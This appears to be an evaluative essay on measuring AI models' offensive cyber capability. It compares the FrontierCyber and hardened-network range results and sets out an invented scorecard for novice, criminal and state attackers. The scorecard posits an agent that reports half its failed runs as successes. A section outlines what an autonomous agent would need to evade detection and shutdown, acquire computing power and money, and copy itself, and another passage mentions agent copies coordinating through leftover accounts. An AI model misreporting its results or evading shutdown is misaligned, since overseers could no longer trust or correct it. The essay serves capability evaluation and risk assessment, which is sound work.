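In September 2026, Irregular reported that the abilities it had observed in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In December, AISI reported that the same model had completed every uninterrupted run on a hardened network. Both findings can be right because the two organizations tested different things.

Irregular's finding draws on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use current, real software and hardware. Each challenge gives the model a security objective with no planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group, Elite. The groups reflect predicted difficulty, and the predictions aren't always right. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the Hard challenges but only 30 percent of the Medium ones. Irregular doesn't state how many Elite challenges there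 are, so it is unclear how much evidence the zero successes provide.

In a FrontierCyber challenge, the model has to defeat a specified product. On a network, the agent can usually choose among machines, accounts and connections, and one weak point may be enough to make progress. Suppose, for illustration, that a network has 20 possible weak points and the agent has an independent 5 percent chance of defeating each one. Its chance of defeating at least one is 64 percent. Designers can therefore protect every part of a network well and still leave a route through it, and finding that route depends largely on orchestration.

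Zero Energy was also less secure than its designers intended, mainly because of the misconfigured router. Irregular's tests had relaxed conditions too. In one, GPT-6 Astra ran its own code through a flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, so the attack would have been incomplete on an ordinary computer. OpenAI's experts reported a complete escape from a hardened browser. Irregular doesn't report how long its runs lasted, so a difference in effort may also partly explain why the two results differ.

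Together, the results suggest that GPT-6 Astra can get through a well-designed network when it has a choice of routes and nobody responds to the attack, but they don't show that it can defeat a particular, fully protected product on demand. The result from Zero Energy is more relevant to a company with hundreds of connected systems, while the one from Irregular is more relevant to the maker of a single product.

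Many attackers don't need to defeat hardened targets. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined public attack frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and that none of the weaknesses they used were new. For this kind of harm, a score on an ordinary, poorly maintained network is more relevant than one on Zero Energy.

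In response to Zero Energy, the NCSC still told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately, as Constantin reports. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) presents the progress of AI models as changing the risk for every organization. The advice is reasonable even if the range overstated the danger, because checking defenses is useful anyway. A government would need stronger evidence to ban a model, since a mistaken ban would also take the model away from defenders.

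### What a sustained operation would need

Ranges test an attack that lasts hours or days. A highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, which doesn't yet exist, would run operations against well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. Besides the ability to attack, it would need to keep itself running. The work falls into five categories, and current ranges cover them unevenly:

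| Category | What ranges cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up and maintaining infrastructure | Almost nothing | The tester supplies the computers, the model and the scaffold |
| Coordination, command and control | Planning and directing one attack | Many copies of an agent keeping a shared plan over a long period |
| Acquiring computing power and money | Nothing | The tester pays for everything |
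| Evading detection and shutdown | Detection, on ranges with monitoring or defenders | Attempts by outsiders to shut down the agent itself |
| Adaptation and improving its own abilities | Changing plans, on dynamic ranges | Improving its own scaffold or adding copies of itself |

Other tests fill some of the gaps. Business simulations show whether an agent can earn and manage money over a simulated year, but not whether it could obtain computers against anyone's wishes. The AISI incident provided some unplanned evidence of coordination between copies, when later agents used the accounts and files that an earlier one had left for them. But an agent that shows each of these abilities separately might still be unable to combine them, and atomic tasks have the same problem.

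How much the omissions matter depends on whether people are behind the operation. A criminal group can rent the servers, pay the bills and restart an agent that someone has shut down, so its agent could do a great deal of damage without being able to do these things itself. However, every task that people do for the agent gives investigators a chance to trace the operation back to them, so attackers have a reason to give the agent more of the work.

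The missing categories are essential for an agent that nobody controls. OpenAI has separate tiers for cyber and for loss of control, and the highest loss-of-control tier includes avoiding detection while carrying out detailed plans and acquiring resources despite active countermeasures. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Twelve successes on Zero Energy provide strong evidence about whether a model can break into a network, but very little about whether it could survive for a month with no one paying for its computers.

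Testers can't safely let an agent acquire real resources, but they could simulate a market for computing power, give the agent a small budget, and have a defender shut down some of its copies during a long campaign. They should report, along with the score, which resources the agent obtained and which they provided. Completing the campaign isn't evidence that the agent can replace a server if it never had to.

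### One scorecard, three attackers

The agent and all the figures in the following scorecard are invented. In every network run, the agent starts inside the network, receives only the objective and has no human help. The two networks are similar in size, but the weak one has old software and poor passwords.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Weak network, no defender | 16 of 20 runs |
| Weak network, an alarm ends the run | 8 of 20 runs |
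| Hardened network, no defender | 2 of 20 runs |
| Weak network, no defender, safeguards on | 1 of 20 runs |
| Unknown flaws in fully protected products | 0 of 20 attempts |
| Failed runs that the agent reports as successes | Half |
| Average cost per run | $100 |

For a **novice** using the public version, the most important result is the one with safeguards on. One success in 20 runs is a 5 percent success rate, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 24 percent. At 5 percent, three independent attempts would have a 14 percent chance of at least one success, and twenty would have a 64 percent chance. The developer therefore also needs to know how quickly it would detect and ban the novice's account. The novice would also have to get into a network, which the scorecard doesn't cover.

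An agent's false reports of success are more misleading on difficult targets. If the agent reports half its failures as successes on both networks, 89 percent of its claimed successes are real on the undefended weak network, but only 18 percent are real on the hardened one. A novice who can't check the claims would usually be wrong to believe them on the hardened network.

The conclusion changes if the developer releases the model's weights or someone finds a reliable way around the safeguards. The novice, who couldn't have done any of this alone, then gains a great deal from an agent that completes between 40 and 80 percent of campaigns on weak networks, depending on whether anyone responds to alarms. As far as novices are concerned, this scorecard supports keeping the weights private and releasing the model only with safeguards that have survived serious attempts to bypass them.

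A **criminal group** is more dangerous with the same agent. Suppose the group has a way around the safeguards and can already get into 20 of 200 companies with its usual methods. If those 20 companies have weak networks, the agent would complete about 8 campaigns when every alarm ends one, and about 16 when none does. The 20 runs would cost $2,000. If each network would take an expert 20 hours, as The Last Ones does, the agent would replace 400 hours of skilled work. The agent's poor result on the hardened network hardly matters, because the group can choose other victims.

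Even the pessimistic estimate is imprecise, since 8 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate of 22 to 61 percent, or about 4 to 12 companies. But 4 would still be worthwhile for the group. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will help hostile actors work faster, more efficiently and at larger scale rather than change their goals. A developer worried about criminals should act on this scorecard without waiting for the agent to beat a hardened range.

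A **state** may want one particular ministry's files, so it can't move on to an easier victim. Its target is probably hardened and defended. The agent completed 10 percent of runs on the hardened network without a defender. If alarms halved that rate, as they did on the weak network, it would complete about 5 percent. Repeated attempts would help a state less than they help the criminals, because the first alarm might close the route for good. The agent also found no unknown flaws in protected products in 20 attempts, although that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 16 percent. On these figures, the agent would add little to what a capable intelligence service can already do against its hardest targets. It could still help the service collect information from many poorly protected suppliers at once.

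But the state is also best able to supply what the agent lacks. Its experts could provide an unknown flaw, correct a bad plan or take over at the step where the agent usually gets stuck. An agent that completes 10 percent of campaigns alone might complete most of them with that help, or might still fail because it loses track of the campaign later. The scorecard has no row for expert help, so it supports a weaker conclusion about states than about criminals. A tester concerned with states should use the next 20 runs to test the agent on the hardened network with an expert team assisting it, and record each time the team has to step in.
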